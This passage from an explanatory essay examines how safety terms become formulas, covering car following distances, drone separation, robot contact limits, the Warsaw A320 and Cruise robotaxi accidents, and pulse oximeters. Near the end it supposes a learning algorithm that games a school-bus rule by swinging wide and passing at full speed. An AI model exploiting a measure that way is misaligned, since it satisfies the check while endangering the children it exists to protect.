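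Assuming the worst about everything gives distances nobody would accept. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a half-second response time. The table gives some of their results, with braking as a fraction of *g* (9.8 m/s²).

| Lead car's braking | Follower at 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) | Follower at 0.3–0.4 *g* | Follower at 0.6–1.0 *g* |
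|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 *g* | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |

Their full table runs from 1.4 to 727 metres. A car that always left 727 metres would be very safe and almost useless.

One proposal is to divide the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour" or "hill with patches of ice". Each region has its own worst case and its own proof. The car then has to determine which region it is in, and it can do so cautiously. For example, in near-freezing weather it can switch to the ice region before it reaches a bridge, even if it hasn't detected any ice.

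Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. They reply that the proof stays exact within each region and only the choice of region involves guesswork. This helps engineers, who can test each region's worst case on a track. But the proof for dry roads helps a passenger only if the car has correctly judged the road to be dry.

### Agreeing on the letters but not the numbers

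An industry standard would be the natural place to settle the parameters, and the engineering association IEEE published one, IEEE 2846, in 2022. According to IEEE's working-group page, *WG*, the standard lists, for each of a set of traffic scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model has to consider. When one car follows another, for instance, the model must allow for the car in front braking hard.

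The standard doesn't specify how hard a developer should assume the lead car can brake. In effect, the industry has agreed on the formula's variables and left each developer to choose the values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find suitable values or ranges, which can depend on the performance the developer is aiming for. Two companies could both follow IEEE 2846 and require different distances. In the example at 30 m/s, with a follower braking at 6 m/s², a company that assumes the lead car brakes at up to 6 m/s² needs 47 metres, and one that assumes up to 9 m/s² needs 72.

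The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and it states that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. It therefore doesn't give regulators a pass-or-fail check.

### The UN's model driver

Regulators chose numbers for one kind of automated driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which first came into force in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Its basic requirement, in familiar legal language, is that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Several formulas then give parts of that phrase an exact meaning.

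For speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation has a table of minimum time gaps for cars, which rise from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. RSS would require 33 metres at 60 km/h, assuming a one-second response, a follower braking at 6 m/s² and the other values used above. Above 60 km/h, the regulation has no table and requires the system to keep whatever minimum distance national law sets. In Germany, this is again a rule containing the word "generally". The regulation originally covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, and the table was not extended when the limit rose to 130 km/h.

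Another formula deals with a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car's wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane line, the time to collision is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just remove the difference in speed, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

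To separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones more generally, the regulation suggests simulating a "competent and careful" human driver in the same situation. It offers two models of this driver, both of which can only brake. In the first, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at up to 0.774 *g*. In the second, the driver predicts whether the two paths will meet and brakes gently at first, then harder as the danger grows.

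Because the models are exact, researchers could test them. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used 38 near-crashes from an American project that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each, another car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the scene, removed the driver's braking, and used each model to control the car instead. If the car had not reacted at all, it would have crashed in 24 of the 38 cases.

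| | Fixed-delay model | Anticipating model |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the real driver | braked later in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked | braked earlier in 28 of 38 cases |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because it waits 1.15 seconds however urgent the situation is. In that time, a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second moves about 0.6 metres, while one swerving at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.7 metres and is well into the lane. The anticipating model can be too cautious, and in one case it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

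Either fault changes what the regulation requires. If an automated car hits a vehicle that the fixed-delay model would also have hit, the manufacturer can call the collision unpreventable, even if an ordinary driver avoided a crash in the same situation. The anticipating model may set a standard that a careful human couldn't meet, because it sometimes slows down before there is anything a person would react to. The real drivers weren't chosen for being careful, and two-thirds were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably average or somewhat worse, so the fixed-delay model's late response is hard to justify. They also note that the regulation doesn't explain where that model's numbers came from.

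The sample is small and covers only cut-ins on fairly straight roads. Even so, this test is more rigorous than any test of the phrase "competent and careful" alone, because a phrase can't be run in a simulator to check whether a car following it would brake half a second late.

The UN did not extend this approach to Regulation No. 185, its general 2026 rules for automated driving. Under the proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers choose their own benchmark but should account for national differences and select their data on human drivers carefully. A simulated driver that can only brake may be a tolerable benchmark for lane-keeping on a motorway, but it would be a poor one for a junction full of cyclists.

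### "Well clear" for drones

American flight rules require pilots to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The rule doesn't give a distance, because pilots judge it by looking out of the window. A drone has nobody on board to look, so its detect-and-avoid system needs a numerical definition of "well clear".

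The US Department of Defense sponsored a panel of researchers from government agencies and laboratories, including NASA and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to find a measurable definition of "well clear". The panel asked how likely a near-collision would be once two aircraft were no longer well clear, if neither took action. Aviation already defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Researchers could estimate the probability by simulating very large numbers of encounters based on radar recordings of real traffic. The panel tuned the candidate definitions so that this probability was only a few per cent. It also considered whether each definition would suit air traffic controllers and the collision-avoidance alarms already fitted to airliners.

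The panel recommended a definition in 2014. RTCA, the body that writes American technical standards for aviation equipment, included a modified version in its standard DO-365 in 2017, and the Federal Aviation Administration based its own equipment standard on that. Under it, a drone and another aircraft are no longer well clear when all three of these conditions hold:

- their heights differ by 450 feet or less
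- they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally if both keep their course and speed
- a measure called modified tau is 35 seconds or less

Modified tau is roughly the time left before the aircraft meet. Dividing the distance by the closing speed would be simpler, but the result is misleading when two aircraft drift together slowly, because it can be several minutes even when they are already close. Modified tau treats 4,000 feet as the point of meeting. If *r* is the horizontal distance in feet and *c* is the rate at which it is shrinking, then

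modified tau = (*r*² − 4,000²) / (*r* × *c*)

and it counts as zero once the aircraft are within 4,000 feet.

Suppose a drone and a light aircraft are flying towards each other on parallel tracks 3,000 feet apart, with a height difference of 300 feet and a combined speed of 400 feet per second. The height and miss-distance conditions hold from the start, so whether the distance is safe under the formula depends on modified tau.

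| Distance still to fly before they pass | Horizontal distance *r* | Modified tau | Well clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 20,224 ft | 49 s | yes |
| 14,000 ft | 14,318 ft | 34 s | no |

The drone and the other aircraft stop being well clear about 36 seconds before they would pass each other, so the drone has to turn, climb or descend before then. If they were 500 feet apart in height, or their tracks were 4,500 feet apart, they would stay well clear throughout.

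If neither aircraft had turned, they would have passed 3,000 feet apart, six times the distance that counts as a near-collision. This is consistent with the definition, because a probability of a few per cent means most violations would end harmlessly. Violations are still worth avoiding, since the drone can't be sure the other pilot will hold a steady course.

The height limit was based on existing air traffic as well as risk. The panel had recommended a height difference of 700 feet, but in American airspace, aircraft flying by sight and aircraft flying on instruments routinely pass 500 feet above or below each other. A 700-foot limit would have classed many of these encounters as violations, so the standard uses 450 feet.

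NASA researchers led by César Muñoz then wrote the algorithms that check the definition and suggest manoeuvres, in software called DAIDALUS. They described the core algorithms in PVS, a language and tool for computer-checked proofs, and proved several properties. One is symmetry, meaning that two aircraft with the same data always agree on whether they are well clear. Another is that two aircraft that hold their course and speed are in violation for at most one unbroken stretch of time. The researchers also ran the software and the mathematical version on the same encounters to check that the results matched. Whether 35 seconds or 4,000 feet is the right figure depends on the simulations and the panel's choice of an acceptable risk, not on these proofs and tests.

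The figures also apply only to certain drones in certain airspace. Later standards use others:

| Situation | Time | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger drones en route | 35 s | 4,000 ft | 450 ft |
| larger drones near airports | none | 1,500 ft | 450 ft |
| other aircraft not transmitting its position | none | 2,200 ft | 450 ft |
| small drones | none | 2,000 ft | 250 ft |

The phrase "well clear" thus has at least four numerical meanings, but these supplement the rule only for machines. Pilots in a cockpit are still bound by the original words. Most of the surrounding law also remains in ordinary language. Sogokon and colleagues describe an earlier project that put British air rules into temporal logic, but it covered only three passages from a document of some 15,000 words.

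### How hard may a robot press?

Factory robots traditionally worked behind fences, and the safety rule was that nobody went inside while they were moving. Robots that share a bench with people will sometimes touch them, so designers need to know how much contact is acceptable. A 2006 international standard, ISO 10218-1, set the same limits for the whole body, allowing a static force of no more than 150 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of an apple) or a power of no more than 80 watts.

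A push that someone would barely feel on the thigh can hurt on the face, so a single limit made little sense. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with separate limits for different parts of the body. Its pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany, where researchers pressed a flat probe 1.4 centimetres square against 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain.

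The specification sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Three-quarters of the measured pain thresholds were therefore at or below the limit, so a robot that presses right up to it will cause most people some pain. The specification allows this because pain begins well before injury. The force limits come instead from a review of 188 earlier publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries such as bruises.

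| Body region | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 110 | 65 |
| Chest (breastbone) | 120 | 140 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 |
| Back of the hand | 190–200 | 140 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 220 |

These figures are for sustained contact, such as a hand trapped against a table. The specification doubles them for a brief knock from which the person can recoil, except for the head and face.

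A robot's controller can't feel a bruise coming, but it can limit the arm's speed. The specification therefore treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k* and links speed to force:

maximum speed = *F* / √(*μk*)

Here *F* is the force limit, and *μ* combines the effective masses of the robot (*m*ᵣ) and the body part (*m*ₕ) as *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms hits a worker's chest. The specification gives a body mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so *μ* is 10.9 and the maximum speed is 280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 metres per second. For a hand, with a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the maximum is about 1.35 metres per second. It is higher because the hand, though stiffer, is much lighter, so the robot pushes it aside. If a worker could lean in far enough for the arm to hit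 her chest, the lower speed applies.

The pressure limit must also be met, and pressure depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. A screwdriver can exert much more pressure than a rounded gripper pushing with the same force. Installers therefore measure both force and pressure at the finished workstation, using instruments with springs and padding that imitate the body.

The specification warns that the table's pressure values come from a single study in a field with little other research. The subjects were healthy adults, and the probe pressed on them slowly, while many accidents involve quick blows. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute in Magdeburg have since struck volunteers with a pendulum to study the effects of brief impacts.

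The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the specification, so the contact limits are now part of a full international standard. They appear in an annex to its second part, which covers complete robot installations. The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because even a slow, padded arm is dangerous if someone fits it with a knife.

### What the accepted formulas had in common

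| Formula | Setting | What it measures | Evidence about harm | Who chose the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS distance | any road | gap, speeds, braking | none needed for the proof | each developer, unless a regulator steps in |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | one function on divided roads | gap, speeds, sideways movement | little published for the fixed-delay model | a UN forum |
| Well clear | certain drones in certain airspace | positions and velocities | simulated near-collisions | a research panel, then RTCA and the aviation regulator |
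| Robot contact limits | one workstation | force and pressure | pain thresholds and injury studies | an ISO committee |

RSS's formula is the most thoroughly proved of the four, but its numbers are the least settled. Although all its quantities can be measured in principle, RSS is meant for every road, and no body with authority over all roads has decided how hard a car may be assumed to brake, which a better proof wouldn't settle. In aviation, by contrast, the panel first agreed on a tolerable risk, then looked for distances that met it, and NASA's proofs came afterwards.

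A phrase such as "safe distance" is easier to replace with a formula in a narrow setting, because one number can suit nearly every case. Robot installers, for example, know which tool the arm holds and which parts of a worker's body it can reach. The UN's experts wrote a table of distances for slow traffic on divided roads. They gave no numbers when the speed limit rose, or when the rules expanded to cover driving in general.

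Data on harm make a numerical limit easier to defend, but someone entitled to decide still has to choose it. The Mainz measurements would have supported a limit at the 25th percentile just as well as one at the 75th, and the aviation panel's simulations would have supported a stricter limit on risk. Authority alone isn't enough either, since the UN forum gave legal standing to a driver model that crashes in situations where ordinary people don't.

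Extra caution also causes fewer problems in aviation and robotics than in driving. A drone that turns away early loses a little time, and a robot arm limited to half a metre per second makes fewer parts per hour. But if a car on a busy motorway leaves 111 metres in front of it, other drivers are likely to move into the gap. Each time one does, the distance becomes unsafe again, so the car has to slow down and the traffic behind it has to brake too.

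## How does what a sensor records differ from the harm?

The formulas for safe distance and safe contact all use measured values, which can differ from the real ones. A car can keep the RSS distance in every sample it records and still hit the car in front if its radar overestimates the gap between them.

### The world and the machine

The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed the standard way of describing this problem in the 1990s, notably in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They held that requirements concern only the world outside the computer (the environment).

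*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The machine is the computer that controls the lift, and the world includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. The two meet at only a few points. The computer can switch the motor on and off, and it receives a signal from a sensor at each floor. The requirement is that the lift comes to the floor where somebody pressed the button, but the computer can't directly sense where the lift is.

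The specification can therefore mention only the motor switch and the floor sensors, and assumptions about the world have to connect it to the requirement. Jackson writes this as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that the requirement *R* follows logically from the assumptions *E* about the environment and the specification *S*. Two of the assumptions in his example are:

- the sensor at a floor is on whenever the lift is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it
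- after the motor stops, a rising lift moves up another 8 inches before it halts

The specification requires the computer to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. At that moment the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor. It rises another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

Suppose the brake wears and the lift coasts for 10 inches. It stops 1.75 inches above the floor, and somebody trips. The program still satisfies its specification, but one of the assumptions has become false. A runtime monitor could detect the fault, because the sensor goes off again once the lift is more than a quarter of an inch too high. But somebody would first have to write the assumption down as something to check.

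Some precise requirements depend on facts the machine cannot detect. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to write as a formula, but an ordinary lift has no sensor that can tell passengers apart.

### Four variables

Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, divide the path from the world to the machine and back into stages, using four kinds of variable:

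- monitored variables are quantities in the world that the system should measure, such as the real gap to the car in front
- input variables are the values that the computer receives from its sensors
- output variables are the values that the computer sends to its devices
- controlled variables are quantities in the world that the system should control, such as how fast the car really slows down

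The requirement relates monitored variables to controlled ones. The software only relates inputs to outputs, so the sensors have to connect the monitored variables to the inputs, and the devices have to connect the outputs to the controlled variables. Parnas and Madey count software as acceptable if the requirement holds whenever the sensors, the devices and the surrounding world behave as the engineers have described.

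They point out that under this definition, if a sensor stops behaving as described, the condition no longer applies and anything the software does counts as acceptable. To address this, they suggest adding weaker requirements for broken devices. A handbook from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, advises engineers to give a reason for each assumption about the environment and to define a status for each monitored variable. The software can then treat a suspect reading differently from a good one.

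Parnas and Madey also note that a system often can't measure the quantity its users care about and has to use a related one. The related quantity is a proxy measure, which stands in for the fact or harm that matters. Jackson gives an example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position.

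### "On the ground" at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Three systems slow an airliner after landing. Ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift, reversers direct engine thrust forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent such deployments in flight, the A320's computers kept both spoilers and reversers locked until the aircraft was on the ground.

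No sensor measures "on the ground". The official investigation, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), lists the conditions that the computers used instead:

- for the spoilers, both main landing-gear struts had to be compressed, or the wheels on both sides had to be turning at a speed above 72 knots
- for the reversers, both struts had to be compressed

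Compressing a strut took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on wheel speed.

The crew came in fast because of reported windshear and banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left strut registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the pilots tried the wheel brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but neither worked. They could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

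Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 59 tonnes. That left about 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, which was enough to compress one strut but less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress two. The wheel-speed condition might have released the spoilers anyway, but the worn, lightly loaded tyres slid over the water on the flooded runway instead of spinning up.

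Every sensor in this account worked. They correctly recorded that the left strut wasn't compressed and that the wheels were turning too slowly. The mistake was assuming that an aircraft on a runway always has weight on both landing gear legs or fast-turning wheels.

That assumption depended on landing speed. Leyman calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Its safety therefore depended partly on how much speed an airline's manual let pilots add in windshear. Airbus's manual allowed 15 knots, which left a margin of 8 for gusts, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left only 3. Flight 2904 was 29 knots too fast as it reached the runway.

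The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said that the aircraft's design had also affected the crew's actions. Leyman thought it pointless to pick out a single cause. By his figures, a trigger that needed only one main leg and the nose leg, as on the Airbus A330, would have stopped the aircraft 2,745 metres along the runway. Keeping to Lufthansa's speed limit would have stopped it after 2,700 metres. Either change would have been just enough to keep it on the runway, but a looser trigger is easier to set off in the air.

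### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove another 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent as an attachment. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from these documents.

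| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | the predicted paths of the other car and the pedestrian suggest a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | the other car hits her |
| −2.0 | the software stops tracking her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | she enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking at once would avoid her |
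| −0.25 | the software commands the taxi to brake and steer |
| 0 | the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classes this as a side impact |
| +1.78 | the taxi stops |
| +1.83 | it begins to pull over |
| +8.8 | it stops for good |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes a subsystem that detected collisions, then chose whether the car should pull out of traffic or stay where it was. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the taxi pulled over because the software classed the impact as a side collision. Even a side collision would have given the taxi no reason to move, since it was already in the kerb lane. A location error kept the software from registering this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

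The software had inferred the type of impact partly from where it was tracking objects just beforehand. The taxi's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped because a wheel was spinning against her body, which the software treated as a problem with the vehicle's motion. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

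A runtime monitor might not have helped. Suppose that the taxi had carried one for this sensible rule:

always ( struck-person implies ( stationary until person-clear ) )

The taxi's data contained no struck person, so *struck-person* was false. The rule would have passed vacuously, as the school-bus formula does on a drive without a school bus. The monitor would have reported no violation while the taxi dragged her along the road.

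Exponent found no failure of hardware or software in the ordinary sense. Koopman concludes that developers must also look for shortcomings in the design, the subject of ISO 21448. The designers had assumed that a car reduces risk by getting out of traffic after a crash. NHTSA records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and acknowledged that the fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise had little chance to discover this in ordinary driving, since it counted no earlier pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The taxi began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could look at the scene. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for a remote operator's confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

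### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two colours in a different ratio from oxygen-poor blood. The device converts that ratio to a percentage using a curve its maker fitted to readings from healthy volunteers breathing low-oxygen air. Skin pigment absorbs light too, so a curve based mostly on light-skinned volunteers can be wrong for people with darker skin.

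*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. For readings of 92 to 96%, which would normally reassure a doctor, the study counted how often the blood test showed an oxygen saturation below 88%, which is dangerously low.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
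| 178 American hospitals, 2014–15 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

A program that checked for a reading of at least 92% would have passed all of these patients. The study used the race in hospital records, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. It covered patients ill enough to need arterial blood tests, so the rates may not apply to healthier people, but Black patients had about three times the rate in both sets of data.

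The usual test of accuracy can hide such a difference. Regulators have commonly allowed a fingertip oximeter a root-mean-square error of up to 3 percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a maker tests ten people with one reading each, and the device is wrong by 1 point for eight of them and by 4 points for the two with dark skin. The result is √((8 × 1 + 2 × 16)/10) = 2, which is well below the limit, so the device passes.

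In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that asked makers of pulse oximeters to test them on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Its draft guidance from January 2025 calls for at least 150 people across the whole range of skin tones and a comparison of accuracy across those tones. The guidance describes what the agency expects to see in an application and doesn't legally bind makers.

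### Five ways for the link to break

| Fault | What happens | Example | Would a more accurate sensor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor proxy | the sensor correctly reports a quantity that doesn't match the fact that matters | the A320's struts | no |
| Measurement error | the sensor reports the right quantity with the wrong value | the oximeter | yes |
| Delay | the right information arrives or takes effect too late | the taxi's late braking | only if it is also faster |
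| Blind spot | the sensor doesn't cover the place or thing that matters | the taxi's lidar near its bumper | no, it needs a different view |
| False assumption | the readings may be right, but a belief about the world is wrong | "pulling over reduces risk" | no |

The taxi's delay was about half a second. At 18.4 miles an hour, the taxi covered roughly 4.4 of the 6.6 metres between it and the woman in that time.

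The categories overlap, since a poor proxy also rests on a false assumption, that the proxy reliably indicates the fact. Separating them is still useful because engineers can fix a poor proxy by measuring something else, while no measurement would have corrected the belief about pulling over until someone thought to question it. A good proxy can also become unreliable later, when designers tune a system to score well on it. Any such list also assumes that people agree on what the harm is, and they often don't.

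### Failing towards "occupied"

Railways have long made some of these faults harmless with the track circuit, which the American engineer William Robinson patented in 1872. A battery sends a small current along one rail, through a relay at the far end of the section, and back along the other rail. While the current holds the relay up, the signal can show clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and most of the current takes that shorter path, so the relay drops and the signal changes to danger.

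A flat battery, a broken wire or a broken rail also makes the relay drop. The circuit then shows "occupied" even when the track is empty, which delays trains but doesn't cause a collision.

This protection depends on the wheels making electrical contact with the rails. Rust, sand or a film of crushed leaves can prevent that contact. The relay then stays up, and the signal shows clear while a train is standing in the section. British engineers call this a wrong-side failure. It is more likely with light trains, which press less heavily on the film, and with trains that have disc brakes, which don't scrub the wheel treads clean. In 2009, stray signals in the Washington Metro's track-circuit equipment left a stationary train undetected. Another train ran into it, and nine people died.

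Some railways fit trains with devices that electrically break down the film on the rails. Others use axle counters, which count the wheels entering and leaving a section. Axle counters work on dirty rails but can't detect a broken rail. After a fault, staff have to confirm the section is empty before they reset the count to zero.

The approach also needs a state that is safe whenever the data are in doubt. A train signal can default to stop, because trains can nearly always wait. The A320's reversers had no safe default, since wrongly registering that the aircraft was on the ground could destroy it in flight, while wrongly registering that it was in the air could send it off the runway. Stopping is usually the safest default for a car, and it would have been for the Cruise taxi, but robotaxis have also blocked fire engines by stopping in the wrong place.

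### Second sensors and safety margins

Adding sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one pedestrian in a million. If glare or fog hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from both, they both miss at least one in 10,000, which is at least a hundred times as many.

The A320's spoiler logic accepted either strut compression or wheel speed as a sign of landing, which seemed to provide this kind of protection. But both signals depended on enough weight reaching the wheels, so high speed and standing water made them fail together. Similarly, a second oximeter would tend to repeat the first one's error if its maker calibrated it on similar volunteers.

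Engineers also have to decide what happens when sensors disagree. If a car brakes whenever either of two sensors detects a person, it is less likely to overlook someone but more likely to brake unnecessarily. Requiring both sensors to detect the person has the opposite effect. A camera on the Cruise taxi recorded the woman's legs, but the software failed to use the image.

A safety margin can cover errors of known size. Suppose that a car must keep a real gap of 20 metres. Its radar can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres, each reading is 0.4 seconds old, and the gap may be closing at 5 metres per second. The program should then require a recorded gap of

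20 + 1.5 + (0.4 × 5) = 23.5 metres

A 1.5-metre margin guarantees the required gap only if the measurement error never exceeds 1.5 metres, a figure that comes from tests in particular conditions. A margin can also create new risks. Doctors could give oxygen at a higher oximeter reading to allow for the device's errors, but too much oxygen can harm some patients with lung disease. A distance margin also doesn't help when a pedestrian is missing from the data.

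### Why "pedestrian" has no formula over pixels

Engineers can check a strut switch against a known load and an oximeter against a blood test. A camera supplies millions of numbers, one set for each pixel, from which the program must determine whether there is a pedestrian in the street.

An engineer might try to define "pedestrian" as a condition on the pixels, such as an upright shape of a certain height with two legs. This leaves out people in wheelchairs, people bending down, and the woman in San Francisco once she was under the taxi. Adding more shapes won't complete the definition, because "pedestrian" has open texture. A more basic obstacle is that a life-size photograph on the back of a bus can produce the same pixels as a real person. A formula must give the same answer for the same pixels, so it will be wrong about either the person or the photograph.

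People recognise a pedestrian by an informal rule, which Jackson calls a designation, but nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of the machine's inputs. Developers therefore train a neural network on images that people have labelled. Leahy and colleagues consider the requirement to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Checking it means examining how the system perceives a person, what it decides and how it carries out the decision. Engineers describe each of these in different terms, and they may be able to verify each one without being able to combine the results.

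They can still specify narrower properties of perception. One is robustness to small changes. If people have labelled an image *x* as showing a pedestrian, the network *f* should satisfy

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than ε

where ε is a small difference in brightness. This is a real formal specification, and for smaller networks a computer can sometimes prove it. But it covers only slight variations on images that somebody has already labelled. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

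Developers can also set a limit on the error rate, such as missing fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. By the same reasoning as for deaths per mile, showing this with 95% confidence requires detecting about 3,000 independent pedestrians without a miss. Consecutive video frames are not independent, since 3,000 of them at ten frames a second last five minutes and may all show the same person. The test images also have to represent the roads where the car will drive, and a good overall rate can hide a bad one for some group, as it did with oximeters.

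Some checks need no labels at all. Dokhanchi and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic for statements about a detector's output over time. A simple rule in this spirit is that people don't vanish:

always ( tracked implies ( tracked until out-of-view ) )

The rule needs the weaker "until", which allows a recording to end while the person is still in view. The Cruise software would have broken the rule two seconds before the impact, when it stopped tracking a woman a few feet away. That was more than a second before she entered the taxi's lane, and early enough for the taxi to slow down. However, people often disappear behind parked vans, so the monitor needs its own reliable way to determine when someone is out of view. A system that never detects a person also satisfies the rule.

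Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out a safety argument for surrounding a learned component with simpler guards that check its environment, its health and its behaviour. The guards can work without a definition of "pedestrian", but they need trustworthy data of their own.

Another option is to require less of perception. The Cruise taxi eventually braked because its software detected something occupying the road ahead and treated it as a possible person. "Occupied" is much easier to write as a formula than "pedestrian". It could mean that at least ten lidar reflections come from inside a box in front of the car and above the road surface. A car following this rule will sometimes brake for a plastic bag. The rule also works only where the lidar has a clear view, and after the collision the taxi's own body blocked the lidar's view of the woman.

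## What happens when a system is tuned to satisfy the measure?

The A320's landing logic failed even though nobody was trying to get a particular reading from its struts. Failure becomes more likely when a designer or a learning algorithm searches for the best score on a measure. One such measure is the school-bus formula, which requires a car within five metres of a bus with flashing lights to be stationary. For human drivers, this is a decent proxy for the children's safety, because anyone who passes a bus on an ordinary road comes within five metres of it.

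If a learning algorithm tries millions of manoeuvres in a simulator and keeps those that save the most time while satisfying the same formula, it could settle on swinging six metres out, across the verge if necessary, and passing the bus at full speed. The search would then have found a case in which obeying the formula protects nobody.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

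### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional effects come from noise. If a carmaker tests a hundred brake designs once each and picks the one with the best result, that design is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky test.

Extremal effects appear when tuning pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Ordinary drivers who rarely brake hard are probably the attentive ones. But a car tuned never to brake hard would hit a child who ran into the road too close for it to stop gently.

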